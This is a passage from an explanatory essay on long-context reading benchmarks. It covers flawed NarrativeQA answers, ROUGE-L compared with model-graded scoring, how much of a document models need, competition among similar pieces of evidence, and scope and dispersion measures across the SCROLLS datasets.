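Some of the reference answers are wrong as well. Bonomo and colleagues found that 8 of the 177 books in NarrativeQA's test set were paired with the summary of a different text. These books account for 320 of about 5,350 questions on books, so a perfect reader could get up to 6 per cent of those questions wrong. Two annotators checked 583 of the questions on the remaining books and accepted only 80 and 85 per cent as well formed and answerable. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was used to correct the question-answer pairs, changed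 38 per cent of them, but many of the changes were harmless rewordings, so that figure overstates the number of errors.

In *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024), Google's PaLM 2-L answered questions about NarrativeQA's books from two retrieved passages. Its answers had a ROUGE-L of only 0.194 out of 1, but a language model that compared them with the reference answers rated 51.7 per cent of them correct, or 64.5 per cent counting partly correct ones.

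In HELMET, GPT-4o gives each NarrativeQA answer a mark for correctness from 0 to 3 and a mark for fluency of 0 or 1:

score = 100 × fluency × correctness / 3

A correct answer with irrelevant additions gets 2 for correctness, which gives it a score of 67. An incoherent or repetitive answer scores zero, no matter how many of the right words it contains.

Summaries are harder to score because two good ones may share few phrases. Yen and colleagues had GPT-4o divide the reference summary into separate claims and check what share of them the model's summary supported (recall). GPT-4o then checked what share of the sentences in the model's summary the reference supported (precision). They combined the two shares into an F1 score based on facts instead of words, and again multiplied it by fluency. On summaries of novels, GPT-4o's judgements agreed closely with human ones, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement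 beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.91 for precision and 0.76 for recall.

| Model and input length | ROUGE-L | GPT-4o's grading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8,192 tokens | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o, 131,072 tokens | 17.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 8,192 tokens | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 131,072 tokens | 16.4 | 3.1 |

With the longer input, a model of one billion parameters scores within a point of GPT-4o on ROUGE-L but 30 points behind it in the grading by facts. GPT-4o's summaries improved when it received more of the novel, but its ROUGE-L score barely rose.

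This experiment didn't use the summaries in SCROLLS, but GovReport scores also seem to fall in a narrow range. On LongBench, Llama2-7B scored 27.3, though its window holds less than half of an average report. GPT-3.5, with four times the window, scored 29.5, and ChatGLM2-6B-32k, a much smaller model than GPT-3.5, scored 32.4. A ROUGE lead of two or three points on GovReport is therefore weak evidence that a model understood the report better. Grading by a model has weaknesses too. Bai and colleagues point out its cost and possible biases, and scores can change when the grading model does.

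### How much of the document a model needs

A simple keyword search selected the passages that PaLM 2-L received, which made up only about 5 per cent of the average book. With a single passage (less than 3 per cent), the stricter rating was still 43.5 per cent. Many NarrativeQA questions therefore seem to depend on one place in the book that shares words with the question, although the model may have answered some of them from memory.

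The LongBench results are similar. In the table above, GPT-3.5 achieved over 90 per cent of its full-document score on both NarrativeQA and Qasper when given only about 1,500 words of retrieved text. Retrieval also helped Llama2, whose window was too small for most of the documents. Bai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that retrieval is no substitute for handling long text well, because even with retrieval Llama2 scored lower than the other two models on average across their question-answering tasks.

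A model without a search system needs the whole text because the answer could be anywhere in it. Yen and colleagues measured how much the full text helps by cutting off stories at different points. They averaged scores over NarrativeQA and two sets of questions about novels from ∞Bench. As the limit rose from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, GPT-4o's score rose from 41.8 to 59.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 35.5 to 59.6. The small Phi-3-mini gained less than two points. The additional text therefore helped only models that could use it, as on QuALITY in 2023.

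Scores can rise when models receive more of a document even if most questions need only a small part of it, because a longer input is more likely to contain that part. The truncation experiment therefore measures access to the relevant text and gives little evidence of whether a model can combine passages from different chapters.

### Separating length from lost evidence

Cutting a document removes evidence as well as length. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, kept the evidence, and added irrelevant text between it and the question. In a separate run, they asked the models to recite the evidence word for word to check that the models could still find it.

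Du and colleagues used filler to lengthen general-knowledge questions to 30,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B recited the evidence perfectly in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy was 24.2 per cent lower than on the short versions. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the researchers masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. They concluded that input length by itself reduces accuracy.

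Results for the larger commercial models were more mixed. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on general knowledge and 7.0 on mathematics. Gemini gained 6.2 points on mathematics, while Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 on general knowledge. If length hurt performance in all models, the results should be more consistent.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, offers another explanation for retrieval tasks. If the evidence has an attention score s* and every other token j a score sⱼ, the softmax gives the evidence a share of

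a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

Suppose the evidence has a score s* of 12 and the input has 30,000 other tokens, each with a score of 0. The evidence still gets 84 per cent of the attention. Adding five tokens that also score 12 reduces its share to 16 per cent, although the input is hardly any longer.

Liu tested this with sentences that assign a four-digit code to a noun, such as a river, and asked small models for the code. At about 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96 to 99 per cent of the time when the filler was random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence. When the filler was sentences in the same form as the evidence, some giving the river a different code, accuracy was between 11 and 21 per cent at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The contradictory sentences caused most of the loss, while sentences about other nouns lowered accuracy only slightly at the shorter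 lengths where Liu could test them separately.

The masked filler used by Du and colleagues turned out to be a poor control. Masking the neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to about 50 per cent, far below its accuracy when the filler was visible. Liu suggests that masking creates long gaps in position that did not occur in the model's training. But blank space did reduce the same model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions, so length may still impair performance on tasks that require reasoning. All but one of Liu's models had three billion parameters or fewer, and the retrieval task is artificial.

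Neither study used SCROLLS data, but the idea of competition helps explain what a real document adds over random filler, which contains no competing details. In a novel where a character moves house three times, the earlier addresses compete with the latest one. A contract may state a duty in one clause and an exception in another.

### Scope and dispersion

Goldman and colleagues argue that input length is a poor description of a task. Finding one figure in a long financial report and summarising a book may involve equally long inputs, but finding the figure requires only a single sentence, while the summary requires facts from throughout the text, mixed with others that do not matter. They consider the summary harder in both scope (how much information it needs) and dispersion (how hard that information is to find). Dispersion is higher when the information is worded indirectly, separated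 by irrelevant text, or not repeated elsewhere in the document.

Their classification separates three SCROLLS datasets that have similar or overlapping purposes:

- **NarrativeQA** has low scope and low dispersion. The retrieval results support this for roughly half of the questions, even though it has by far the longest documents in SCROLLS.
- **QuALITY** has low scope but high dispersion. Most questions need only a moderate amount of text, but the clues are often indirect, like the alien's colour in the story about Korvin.
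- **GovReport** is high on both. A summary of nearly 500 words has to cover the whole report, and the writer must decide which facts are important.

By this account, the hardest of the three to read well is neither the longest nor the one with the lowest scores. But these placements are judgements and can be wrong. Goldman and colleagues also put LRA's Retrieval task in the group with high scope and high dispersion, and a convolutional network with a reach of 8 bytes later scored over 90 per cent on it.

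Qin and colleagues turned the two ideas into measurements. If the evidence takes up S of a document's L tokens, and H is the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last, then

scope = S / L

dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

In a contract of 10,000 tokens with two relevant clauses of 100 tokens each, scope is 200/10,000, or 2 per cent. Dispersion is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the clauses. If they are 3,900 tokens apart, it is 3,900/9,800, or about 0.4. Both measures use the passages that support the answer, whereas the spread that Shaham and colleagues calculated for SCROLLS uses the places where the answer's words first occur. Neither measure captures indirect wording. A third measure, reasoning depth, counts the steps in the longest chain in which each step depends on the one before.

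Qin and colleagues applied the measures to 6,550 questions on natural documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Of the SCROLLS datasets, only NarrativeQA regularly has documents that long. The researchers tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and estimated the effect of each property while holding the others constant. The table compares questions at the 75th and 25th percentiles within each task.

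| Property | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Scope | −2.14 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 |
| Input length | −1.66 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 |

Length also mattered more when the evidence was scattered. Scores were 1.13 points lower on longer documents than on shorter ones at low dispersion, and 2.01 points lower at high dispersion. These differences are real but small, and they are correlations. Gemini 3.8 Flash even scored slightly higher when scope was greater. The results support Goldman and colleagues' view that length is only one source of difficulty, but they don't show that the other properties matter far more.

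### The case for natural documents

Synthetic tests avoid several of the problems described here because a program can generate new text that no model has memorised, place the evidence at any distance and check the answer exactly. Natural documents have fixed lengths, so most of those in SCROLLS are now short compared with models' context windows.

But a simple synthetic test may measure very little. Yen and colleagues ranked 35 models on synthetic tasks and on more realistic ones at 131,072 tokens. No synthetic task had an average rank correlation above 0.8 with the realistic ones. On the standard needle-in-a-haystack test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 100 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 36.2. On questions about long stories, Llama scored 43.2 and Gemini scored 59.6. Synthetic tests with many similar needles separated the models better, which fits Liu's findings about competition. The best predictor was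 a set of question-answering tasks that place the right passage among real Wikipedia passages on related subjects. These tasks use natural language, and the designer can choose their length.

Natural documents also contain difficulties that a test designer might not think of, such as a character whose motives only become clear later, or a report that qualifies its main finding in an appendix. For this reason, GovReport and QuALITY are still useful tests of careful reading at lengths that people often give to models. Better scoring would improve GovReport more than longer reports would. NarrativeQA, the only SCROLLS dataset with documents long enough to strain a large context window, needs corrected answers and a check for whether models have memorised the plots.

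It would also help to report scores separately for questions whose evidence is far apart. Qasper and ContractNLI already have their supporting passages marked, so researchers could calculate scope and dispersion for both without new annotation.
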